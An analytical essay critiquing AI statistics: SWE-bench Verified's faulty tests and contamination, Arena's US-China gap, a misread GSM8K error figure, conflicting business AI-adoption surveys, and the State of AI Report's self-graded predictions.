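By the time the AI Index came out in April 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The company had created this version of the benchmark in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and removed those that seemed unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced the decision on 23 February and recommended that other developers stop reporting scores too.

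OpenAI based this decision partly on an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem, for example, required a program to read type hints, which are labels that show what kind of data a piece of code expects. The tests required a function named "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used another name would fail.

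In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three bugs. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests because of the other two. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3, which were more likely than average to be faulty. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362.

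OpenAI also found evidence of contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test questions or answers. Its researchers used GPT-5 to test what three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's identification number. In a separate case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software it was repairing, and the hidden tests required exactly that detail.

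OpenAI has a commercial interest in abandoning SWE-bench Verified. METR notes that Anthropic's models led on the benchmark for most of its history, so OpenAI had less to lose than its rival. But OpenAI published examples that outsiders can check, and it found evidence of contamination in its own model too. Epoch AI, an independent group, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

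Later scores make contamination look more important. In a Hacker News discussion of the audit, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, a co-creator of SWE-bench wrote that the benchmark was now saturated, with a top score of 93.9%. If 82 of the 500 problems were impossible to solve fairly, a model could fairly score at most about 84%. A model that scored 93.9% must have solved at least about 50 of the 82. Either the auditors exaggerated the difficulty of those problems, or the model had information that wasn't in the descriptions. OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.2 solve 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and took this as a sign of contamination.

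The AI Index doesn't mention the audit in its passage on SWE-bench. Its scores for the benchmark date from February, so the announcement may have come too late for the chapter. Even so, the report uses SWE-bench in its first takeaway, and it came out about two months after OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark.

### The 2.7% gap between the United States and China

Stanford HAI also reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where visitors enter a request, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena uses the votes to give each model a chess-style rating, called its Arena score. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The 39-point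 difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

This percentage means very little, because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score without changing any ranking or predicted result, but the 39-point gap would then be 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000 points, the gap would be 8.4%.

The difference in points does have a meaning. Under the standard chess formula, the stronger model's expected win rate is:

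expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

For a difference of 39 points, this predicts that voters will prefer the American model to the Chinese one in about 56% of comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win for each.

Converting the chapter's other point gaps to expected win rates in the same way makes them easier to understand. In February 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 5 points behind the American leader, which gives the leader an expected win rate of 51%. In early 2023, OpenAI led Google by 205 points, an expected win rate of about 76%. By March 2026, only 22 points separated the best models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, so the first would be expected to beat the fourth only 53% of the time. Voters now find Arena's leading models hard to tell apart, and the Index's main conclusion about them doesn't depend on the misleading percentage.

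Whether the gap between the two countries has closed depends on the test. On SWE-bench Verified, the Chinese company MiniMax's M2.5 solved 75.8% of the problems under the common setup, one point behind the leader. But on ARC-AGI-2, which asks models to work out the rule behind an abstract puzzle from a few examples, the chapter's chart of the 15 best results includes no Chinese model. Those results range from 38.5% to 84.6%, so the leading Chinese models either scored below 38.5% or weren't on the leaderboard. "Effectively closed" reasonably describes what Arena's voters see, but it is too broad for AI performance in general.

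Votes also don't measure correctness, since voters may favor longer answers, a particular style or whichever answer comes first. Stanford HAI acknowledges these biases and uses a version of the ranking that adjusts for style, which should reduce some of them.

The chapter also summarizes a more fundamental criticism. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, argues that companies can gain an advantage by testing or replacing versions of a model outside the public record. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and luck typically moves each measured score about 10 points up or down. The highest-scoring version will appear, on average, about 15 points better than it really is, which is most of the 22 points separating the top four companies.

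The 15 points gained by luck in this example should disappear if Arena rates the released model only on new votes. Private testing can also help a company find a better version, in which case the higher score is accurate. The size of the distortion therefore depends on how Arena handles the private results and how many versions a company tries.

Singh and colleagues' second argument is that some companies have access to more data from Arena than others, and that training on more of this data improves a model's results on tests based on Arena. A model could therefore rise in the ranking by learning what Arena's visitors like, without becoming much better at anything else. Collecting new votes would not correct this problem. In a related case in 2025, critics accused Meta of using specialized versions of Llama 4 to improve its leaderboard position, and of possibly training on benchmark questions.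 Meta disputed the claims.

Stanford HAI lists the warning about Arena in the chapter's highlights, but still uses Arena to compare American models with Chinese ones, leading companies with each other, and open-weight models (whose internal values anyone can download) with closed ones. A large error in Arena's results would affect all three comparisons.

### The "42% error rate" on GSM8K

Another of the chapter's highlights is a warning that benchmarks have "error rates up to 42%". Stanford HAI attributes the 42% figure to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The warning about benchmark quality is sound, but the figure is almost certainly wrong.

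It comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a way to find faulty questions without reading thousands of them. The method starts from the common assumption that a model's average score is a good summary of its ability. If so, a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the model's ability and the question's difficulty. The paper writes the chance that model i answers question j correctly as σ(θᵢ − zⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that converts the difference into a probability.

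If this assumption holds, models that get one question right should also tend to get the others right, which researchers can test. A question with a wrong answer key often breaks this pattern, because strong models lose the point for answering correctly while some weaker models make the same mistake as the key. Truong and colleagues measured how well each question fit the pattern, using results from up to 91 models. They then asked reviewers to examine the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks.

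The main measure, Precision@50, is the share of those 50 questions that turned out to be invalid. It measures how good the method is at finding faulty questions, but it can't give a benchmark's overall error rate because the 50 questions aren't a random sample. Similarly, if customs officers search the 50 most suspicious bags at an airport and find contraband in 42, that doesn't show that 84% of all bags contain contraband.

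Stanford HAI appears to have made a second mistake. Its chart labels the vertical axis "Precision@50" and gives values of 2%, 6%, 9%, 23%, 26%, 31% and 42%. But one question out of 50 is 2%, so every Precision@50 value must be an even percentage, and 9%, 23% and 31% are impossible. Truong and colleagues print the number of invalid questions beside each bar in their own chart, and they report a highest precision of 84%, which is 42 out of 50. Stanford's researchers probably copied these counts and added percent signs, which would explain both the odd numbers and the 42.

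If that is right, reviewers found 42 faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious ones in GSM8K. The share in the whole benchmark is much lower: Truong and colleagues, citing earlier work, say about 5% of the questions are invalid. That earlier work had marked 88 of the 997 questions they used for their own tests as invalid, or 8.8%. Their reviewer found another 16, which brings the share to about 10%.

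The error rate is higher if it includes grading problems. Of the first 100 questions reviewed, about 30 were invalid, but around 28 of those had a grading problem and only two had an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. In one case, the automated grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". The grading problems made the published scores inaccurate, but they came from the software that one leaderboard used, and the affected questions would be fine with a better grader.

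Even if only 5% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, they can decide the ranking when leading models answer almost every valid question correctly. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before researchers corrected the benchmark and the second-highest afterward.

Sanmi Koyejo, one of the paper's co-authors, is also on Stanford's list of contributors to the technical performance chapter, so someone who could have spotted the error was involved in the chapter. The list doesn't show what he worked on or whether he saw the chart before publication.

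### How quickly the scores go out of date

A benchmark is saturated when top systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. Stanford HAI gives many examples of this. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best 15 models all score between 87% and about 91%. Rewording the instructions can change a model's score by around 2%, so some differences between models ranked next to each other may be due only to wording.

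When models' scores on a test become too close together, the usual solution is a harder test. Researchers introduced MMLU-Pro in 2024 for this reason, as a harder version of MMLU with ten possible answers to each question. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo was 1% on MMLU and 9% on MMLU-Pro, but within two years the leading models' scores on MMLU-Pro were close together too.

The same has happened with coding benchmarks. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since examined that benchmark for faults too. The latest edition of an annual report could still show a score from the start of such a rise after the rise had ended.

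Scores in the 2026 edition come from different dates as well. For Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, it gives the best result of 2025, which was 38.3%, up from under 10% a year earlier. Its chart for ARC-AGI-2 extends into February 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. An earlier preview of the model had scored 45.1%. Scores on both benchmarks were rising so fast that neither the 38.3% nor the 84.6% is a safe guide to what the best models can do as of December 2026.

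Besides contamination and companies' secrecy, Stanford HAI warns that developers test their models with different instructions, and that many widely used benchmarks lack measures of statistical significance or the software needed to repeat the tests.

The chapter includes a test that can reveal whether a model relies on familiar wording. Corrêa and colleagues had AI models plan sequences of actions, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 problems, and LAMA, a traditional planning program, solved 204. The researchers then scrambled the descriptions but kept the problems' logical structure. LAMA still solved 204, but GPT-5 fell to 152. The first result alone would have suggested that GPT-5 was as good a planner as LAMA.

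The chapter's warnings are often more useful than its headline numbers. The top takeaways give the scaled coding score and the 2.7% gap without the explanations needed to interpret them. It is safer to quote the raw score with its date and test conditions, for example that in February 2026 the best model solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified under a common setup. For current results, readers need the benchmark's own leaderboard or a continuously updated tracker. They also need to check whether the test has changed. In February 2026, for instance, Epoch AI made major improvements to the software it uses to run models on SWE-bench Verified, so part of any later rise in scores could come from the new software.

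## Business surveys and the share of firms that use AI

The AI Index and most other reports take adoption rates from surveys, because benchmark scores don't measure whether people use the systems. The survey results vary widely. For the United States in late 2025, the Census Bureau put the share of firms using AI at 18%, while a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta put it at 78%. The AI Index reports 88% for organizations worldwide.

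The 88% figure comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, one of the Index's data suppliers. McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries in mid-2025 (The Montana Standard), and Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) wrote up the results. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports 89% for the next survey.

The U.S. Census Bureau estimates the share of firms that use AI from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which it runs every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts that share at 17% to 20% for December 2025 to May 2026.

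The Atlanta Fed's 78% is the American figure from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a study in four countries. The study's headline figure is that 69% of firms use AI.

| | Tinkoff and colleagues (McKinsey) | U.S. Census Bureau | Yotzov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,719 people in 97 countries | About 1.2 million US businesses with employees | Nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia |
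| Who answers | Staff at all levels, including top executives | Someone at the business | Mostly chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers |
| What counts as use | "Regular use" of AI in at least one business function | Use "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks | Current use of any technology on a list of seven |
| Weighting | By each country's share of world GDP | Every firm counts equally | By employment, except in Australia |
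| Response rate | Not stated | About 10% | Described as high, but not stated |
| Rate | 89% | 17% to 20% | 69% overall, 78% in the US |

McKinsey weights its survey responses by country but not by company size, and 36% of its respondents work for organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Such companies are rare. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note by a Federal Reserve economist, shows that firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of American firms. McKinsey's percentages are also shares of respondents, so two colleagues who both replied might count as two organizations.

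The "69% of firms" figure is misleading in a different way. According to a note under the chart in Yotzov and colleagues' paper, the American, British and German results are weighted by employment. The American 78% therefore means that firms employing about 78% of workers use AI somewhere, not that 78% of firms or workers use it. If every firm in the American sample counts equally, the rate is 69.4%, which is easy to confuse with the four-country average because the two happen to be almost the same.

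### How counting and wording change the rate

The worked example in this table shows how much the method affects the result. The shares of firms and jobs are Allen's figures for the United States. In the last column, the rates for the two largest size classes come from the U.S. Census Bureau, and the other rates are invented so that the totals roughly match the published ones.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Use AI in producing goods or services | Use AI in any function |
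|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 10% | 17% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 10% | 25% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 11% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 12% | 37% |

If every firm counts equally, the rate for any function is:

0.95 × 17 + 0.026 × 25 + 0.015 × 32 + 0.009 × 37 = 17.6%

If each firm counts in proportion to its employees, the same firms give:

0.266 × 17 + 0.076 × 25 + 0.097 × 32 + 0.562 × 37 = 30.3%

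The narrower question, about using AI to produce goods or services, gives a rate of 10.0% when every firm counts equally and 11.2% when firms are weighted by employment. The rate for the same firms can therefore be 10% or 30%, depending on the question and the weighting.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper by Census Bureau economists and colleagues, puts the share of firms using AI at 18% for November 2025 to January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Under the old, narrower question, the employment-weighted share was about 11% in late 2025, according to an estimate in Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*. Weighting made a larger difference under that question in February 2024, when the share was 5% unweighted and 9% weighted.

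The rate also depends on whether the question is about the firm or its workers. In the same survey and months, 23% of firms had workers who used AI for tasks at work, or 41% when firms are weighted by employment. Some of those firms did not report using AI in any business function, presumably because employees had started using a chatbot on their own initiative. The survey therefore supports four defensible rates between 18% and 41%.

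### What weighting leaves unexplained

Allen thinks the most important reason for the gap between the 18% and the 78% is that the surveys sample and count different things. This seems to explain less than half of the gap, judging by the employment-weighted Census rate of 32%, which was published a month after his note. Weighting by employment multiplies the Census rate by 1.8, but the 78%, which is also employment-weighted, is still 2.4 times higher.

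The list of technologies probably explains part of the remainder. Executives in the Atlanta Fed's survey chose from seven options: text generation, visual content creation, data processing with machine learning, image processing, robotics, autonomous vehicles and "other". A manager who would answer no to a general question about AI may recognize that the firm's sales-forecasting software fits one of these options. The American rate falls from 78% to 54% when only text generation with large language models counts.

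European data support this explanation. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) describes a European Union survey that lists eight AI technologies and covers their use for any business purpose. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. About 7% of American firms used AI in production in early 2025, so the European ratio would imply that 34% used it for any purpose, but the Census Bureau's broader question found only 17%. The paper suggests that this single general question may miss uses that a list would catch, and notes that special Census questionnaires with longer lists have found higher rates.

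Survey results also depend on who answers. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives know best what their own firms do. In the American and British surveys, staff recruit the executives by telephone, confirm their positions and pay them nothing. This helps keep out impostors, who can make up as many as 80% of the supposed specialists in paid online surveys. But Allen notes that executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI. In the Census survey, 10% to 11% of respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI. Even if all of those businesses did, the firm-weighted rate would rise only to about 29%.

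Nonresponse is harder to assess. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses answers from about 117,000 businesses, so random sampling error is small, but roughly nine in ten of the businesses contacted did not reply. An observed 18% would mean a true rate of 10% if firms that use AI were twice as likely to reply as other firms, and 31% if they were half as likely. There is no particular reason to believe either assumption, and a larger sample with the same response rate would not resolve the uncertainty.

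McKinsey's 88% is the hardest figure to reproduce. In the Census survey, only 50% to 60% of very large firms report using AI even in information, professional services and finance, the sectors where it is most common, so a sample made up entirely of such firms would still fall well short of 88%. Timing doesn't explain the gap either, because McKinsey collected its answers several months before the Census economists did. The most likely explanations are that McKinsey's figure reflects a looser definition of use and that people interested in AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, though McKinsey publishes too little about its recruitment for outsiders to test the second.

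Surveys of groups with a particular membership also find high rates of AI use. In August 2026, 86% of 2,473 former participants in a Goldman Sachs program for small businesses said they used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). People who apply for business training aren't typical owners, and the article warns that the findings don't represent all small businesses. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports that a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found a rate of 66%.

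The Census figure is the best available estimate of the share of American businesses that use AI, as Allen also concludes, though the survey's general wording probably makes it somewhat low. He treats the Atlanta Fed's 78% as an upper bound on how many people could have access to AI at work.

### The Census Bureau's break in November 2025

From September 2023 until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November 2025 it replaced those words with "in any of its business functions". The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once, and nearly all of the increase came from the new wording. A chart that joins the two series would make AI use appear to grow by 70% in a few weeks.

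The Bureau had chosen the narrow wording to capture significant use and leave out trivial cases such as drafting emails, but it also left out some substantial uses. For example, a company that had automated its customer service with AI might well have answered no, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. In the European survey, 21% of the firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales.

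Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would not produce a reliable continuous series, because the jump varied by industry. Allen finds that the rate rose by 47% in professional services (10.6 percentage points) and by 159% in manufacturing (7.5 points). This makes sense because a law firm that uses AI probably uses it to produce legal work, while a furniture maker may use it only for advertisements. Describing growth separately before and after the question changed is safer. Under the old question, use rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to about 10% in September 2025. Under the new one, it stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, although it rose among firms with at least 20 employees.

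The old series misled people even before it ended. Mint's article, which used results released on 20 November 2025, took a one-percentage-point fall in the employment-weighted rate as a sign that demand for AI was "surprisingly flimsy". Use in production may have stalled at large companies that autumn, but the data gave little information about marketing, accounting or administration, where much of the new use was. Even the Census economists' poster on the new results defines current use by the old wording in a note.

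### "Population adoption" of 53% and 28.3%

Surveys of individuals have similar problems. For example, one of the AI Index's top takeaways is that generative AI "reached 53% population adoption within three years". The next sentence puts Singapore at 61%, the United Arab Emirates at 64% and the United States at 28.3%, in 24th place. A reader would naturally conclude that 53% is the world average and that Americans use AI about half as much as everyone else.

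The 53% can't plausibly be an average of that ranking. Suppose that all 23 countries ranked above the United States were at 64%, and all those below it were just behind at 28.3%. For the average to reach 53%, about 69% of the people covered would have to live in the top 23 countries. Two of those countries, Singapore and the Emirates, are small. Stanford HAI also notes that adoption closely follows income per person, so most of the others are presumably rich countries, which hold a minority of the world's people. The 53% must therefore describe a different population, use a different definition, or both. The two figures almost certainly come from different studies, but the takeaway doesn't cite either one.

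The 53% looks like the results of American surveys. In November 2025, the Real-Time Population Survey, which is quarterly and designed to represent the US population, found that about 50% of people used generative AI outside work and 41% of the workforce used it for their jobs. The share using it for either purpose was therefore at least about 50%, far above 28.3%. If the 53% is also an American figure, Stanford HAI gave two incompatible rates for the United States in one paragraph.

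The 28.3% may still be useful for comparing countries, if the ranking used the same method for every country. But it would be misleading to subtract it from the 53% or to present it as the share of Americans who have tried a chatbot. Neither figure is comparable with the 88%, which is a share of organizations, not people.

### Depth of use and effect on earnings

Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. In the Census data, 57% of these firms use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week.

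McKinsey measures how deeply organizations use AI by asking whether they are experimenting with it, running pilots or "scaling" it. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents at organizations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%.

These figures are higher than the single-digit rates of agent deployment that the AI Index reports for nearly every business function because they count companies that scale agents in at least one function. If one company scales agents in IT, another in marketing and another in customer service, all three count toward the share scaling agents somewhere, but only one counts in each function. In McKinsey's 2026 data, the share scaling agents in any single function is at most about 12%.

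AI use has not led to widespread effects on earnings. Only 37% of respondents attributed any share of their organization's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI, however small. The figure was 39% a year earlier, which Tinkoff and colleagues reasonably treat as unchanged. Only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and also called its value significant.

Even the 37% may be too high, because it rests on respondents' impressions rather than company accounts. Some respondents are junior staff, who may know little about how AI has affected their employer's profits. Executives in the four-country study were less positive. About 89% reported no effect on productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. The two studies measure different things, however. Yotzov's team defines productivity as sales per employee, and AI could raise profits by cutting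 costs without changing that figure. Still, in both studies, far more firms use AI than report an effect from it.

Individuals are much more enthusiastic. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of the respondents who use AI at work said it had improved their own productivity. Both answers could be accurate if the time saved goes into extra drafts, checking or longer breaks. People may also overestimate how much time a tool saves them, and a survey can't show which explanation is right.

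### McKinsey's commercial interest

McKinsey sells advice on AI, and Tinkoff and Van der Veken are global leaders of QuantumBlack, its AI consulting business. The firm benefits if executives believe that nearly all their competitors use AI, and also if they believe that most are using it badly and need help. The flat earnings figure therefore also suits McKinsey's interests, though it might look like an admission against them.

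The recommendations deserve more suspicion than the trends. Tinkoff and colleagues compare the 6% of respondents they call "high performers" with everyone else and find that nearly three-quarters of the high performers have fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. Companies hire consultants for this kind of project. The high-performer group also has only 92 respondents, so its percentages could easily be off by nine points by chance. Successful companies may also have more money for such projects, and a manager who has just rebuilt a department around AI has a motive to say that it succeeded.

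The survey is more useful for comparing years, as long as the definition stays the same. A bias that affects both years equally would leave the trend roughly intact, unless the mix of respondents changed. The rise from 78% to 88% in 2025 is not a consistent comparison, because McKinsey changed its definition that year from having "adopted" AI to using it regularly. The 2025 and 2026 surveys share a definition. Between them, adoption barely changed, while the share of organizations scaling AI across the business rose from 38% to 44%.

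McKinsey's respondents also make predictions, which can be compared with the next survey's results. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The samples were similar, and the pattern also held among the 552 people who answered both surveys. The share expecting cuts over the following year has since risen to 39%. If these respondents overestimate by the same proportion, about 17% will report cuts in 2027.

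## The State of AI Report and companies' reports on themselves

Most of the State of AI Report consists of other people's results, which Benaich and a small team choose, summarize and put on slides, whereas McKinsey collects its own survey answers. Benaich and Chalmers (2024) ask readers to treat *State of AI Report 2024* as a collection of "the most interesting things we've seen". Such a collection can be one-sided even if every slide is accurate, so the choice of material matters as much as the accuracy.

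### How the report is made

The ninth edition of the *State of AI Report* came out on 8 October 2026, according to Air Street Capital's guide to the series. Recent editions have sections on research, industry, politics and safety, followed by predictions. The earliest had a section on talent instead of safety. The slide deck grew from 156 pages in 2018 to 313 in 2025.

The investor Ian Hogarth was co-author until 2022. Alex Chalmers, the co-author in 2024, also worked for Air Street Capital. Three collaborators helped with the 2025 edition, including a graduate student and a technology policy fellow at Stanford. Benaich also sends drafts to outside reviewers. He thanked 12 by name in 2024 and 17 in 2025, but the 2024 deck doesn't list what each reviewer checked.

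Reviewers can catch a wrong number or an overstated claim, but they are less likely to notice a result that was left out of the draft. Benaich writes that much of the work goes into "deciding what deserves your attention", but neither his 2026 launch essay nor the introduction to the 2024 deck gives a rule that someone else could use to choose the same slides. Epoch AI's criteria for notable models also require judgment, but they are written down.

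### What an investor may favor

In *Full Reference for LLMs*, a page written for AI systems to read, Benaich calls the report independent because no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it. That rules out one kind of pressure, but Air Street Capital still does better if investors, founders and customers are optimistic about AI. The firm invests between $500,000 and $10 million in each AI company it backs, and it recently announced a third fund of $232 million.

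An investor also sees some parts of the field more clearly than others, and the 2026 launch essay gives a lot of space to revenue, funding and new products. In one comparison, the 75th-percentile growth rate over a year was 256% for companies built around AI and 90% for companies that had added AI to existing software. Three-quarters of the companies in each group grew no faster than their group's figure. Benaich warns that the comparison doesn't establish that adopting AI causes faster growth, but says he suspects it does. He also attributes much of the gap between people who do and don't benefit from AI to a "human skill issue". He may be right, but as an investor in AI products he has an interest in that explanation.

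In the launch post for the 2025 edition, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), Benaich wrote that 44% of US businesses pay for AI, citing data from the payments company Ramp. His later summary of the same edition correctly describes the figure as adoption among Ramp's customers. The Census Bureau's rate for all US businesses was less than half that.

Benaich's disclosure of his investments is also incomplete. In the 2026 essay, he identifies the protein-design company Profluent as one of his investments. Two paragraphs later, he describes progress at the drug developer Enveda without mentioning a stake, although Air Street Press' *2025 Year in Review* lists Enveda in his "angel and pre-Air Street portfolio".

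He does include bad news for investors. The same essay cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 45 data center projects, worth nearly $68 billion, in one quarter of 2026.

### The 2025 practitioner survey

Benaich's team recruited respondents for the 2025 survey with an open call. *State of AI Report survey* (2025), a listing on Product Hunt, where people announce new technology products, asked visitors for ten minutes of their time. The listing had only three followers, so most respondents presumably heard about the survey elsewhere.

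Of about 1,200 respondents, 95% used AI at work or at home, 76% paid for it out of their own pockets and 92% reported higher productivity. An open call can produce numbers like these even if AI use is much less common. Suppose that 40% of professionals use AI, and that users are 30 times as likely as non-users to answer a survey about it. Users would then make up 95% of the respondents:

(40 × 30) ÷ (40 × 30 + 60 × 1) = 95%

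In his summary of the 2025 edition, Benaich describes the respondents as engaged, highly educated and geographically concentrated, and says the survey doesn't give an adoption rate for the population. Outlook Business' *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI*, however, applied the result to all professionals in those places. It also called the productivity gains "measurable", although the respondents were reporting their own impressions.

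The launch essay for 2026 doesn't mention a second survey. Without one, the results can't show a trend.

### The prediction record

Each edition ends with up to ten predictions for the next 12 months, which the authors grade in the following edition as hits, partials or misses. Through the 2026 edition, the State of AI Report had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The authors publish two success rates:

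strict hit rate = hits ÷ all graded predictions = 33 ÷ 69 = 48%

rate with half credit = (hits + ½ × partials) ÷ all graded predictions = 39.5 ÷ 69 = 57%

The difference between the two rates is much larger for the predictions made in 2025, because half of them were partials. The last three columns of the table show the success rate if a partial counts as nothing, half a hit or a full hit.

| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Partial = 0 | Partial = ½ | Partial = 1 |
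|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years since 2018 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

Giving half credit raises the 2025 result from 20% to 45%, and giving full credit makes it equal to the 2024 result.

None of these rates can show whether the predictions were well calibrated, because the authors don't attach probabilities to them. Two hits among Benaich's ten predictions from 2025 are what he should have expected if he gave each a 20% chance, but he was badly overconfident if he gave each an 80% chance. Nobody can apply Metaculus's scoring formulas here either, because they need a stated probability.

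Readers can now vote on the nine predictions for 2027, which may eventually provide probabilities, though from readers rather than Benaich. One of the nine will be hard to grade. The State of AI Report says that every prediction is written to be checkable, with a named event, a threshold or a deadline, but its *AI predictions for 2027* lists this one only as "AGI 2027". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term that the report's 2025 edition said has no agreed definition.

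### A hit, a partial and a miss

One of the two 2025 predictions graded as correct was that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's ranking for web development. The State of AI Report notes that this was a lead on one type of task, not overall. The grade is fair because the prediction required a lead on only one major leaderboard, though that also made it easier to fulfill. In the same edition, Benaich describes the frontier as a race between three American companies.

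The State of AI Report graded its prediction about data centers as partly correct. The prediction was that local opposition would take the United States "by storm" and would sway certain elections in 2026. The first part came true. Opposition became a campaign issue, critics of data centers won primaries, and a Gallup survey in March found that 71% of Americans opposed having an AI data center in their area. But the report graded the prediction in October, before the November elections, which was too early to fully settle the second part. Even so, the prediction comes first in *The Calls We Got Right*, the report's list of its best predictions.

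The State of AI Report calls a prediction from 2024 its worst recent miss. It predicted that investment in humanoid robots would decline as companies struggled to find a market, but investment rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025. The report says it underestimated how strongly a good story attracts investors. The mistake is surprising in a report by a venture capitalist, but it fits the wider record. In the report's analysis of its predictions through 2024, those about investment scored only 38%, with half credit for partly correct predictions, compared with 75% for those about industry. There were only four investment predictions, so one more hit would have raised the 38% to at least 50%.

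### Self-grading and the choice of questions

The authors admit that they grade their own predictions and that grading involves judgment. They publish a reason for every grade so that readers can disagree, and they seem to have been generous in marking some predictions correct.

In 2021, the State of AI Report predicted that a small model would match the best result on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth of the leading model's parameters. The leading model had 2.44 billion parameters and an accuracy of 90.88%. The report later counted the prediction as correct, but the model it cited met neither condition. That model had 475 million parameters, about a fifth as many as the leading model, and an accuracy of 89.53%.

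The State of AI Report also counts as correct its 2023 prediction that an AI-generated song would enter the top 10 of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's list of top hits for 2024. As evidence, it cites a song that, by the report's own account, had already succeeded the year before, and another that reached number 27 in Germany.

In a third case, they changed the wording, although they say they never edit a prediction after publishing it. In 2023, they predicted that a large AI company would acquire a company making chips for running AI models. A play-money prediction market, *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip*, preserves that version and shows a 31% chance. When Benaich and Chalmers graded the prediction a year later, it read "acquires or builds", and they counted it as correct because large technology companies were developing their own chips. The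 scorecard now notes the change but still displays the broader wording. The market's rules said that it would follow the report's verdict, so their decision also settled other people's bets.

Regrading these three as misses would lower the strict hit rate only modestly, from 48% to 43%. The authors have also been strict with themselves. In 2018, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They graded the prediction a miss a year later and kept that grade, even though chips became central to American export controls by 2022.

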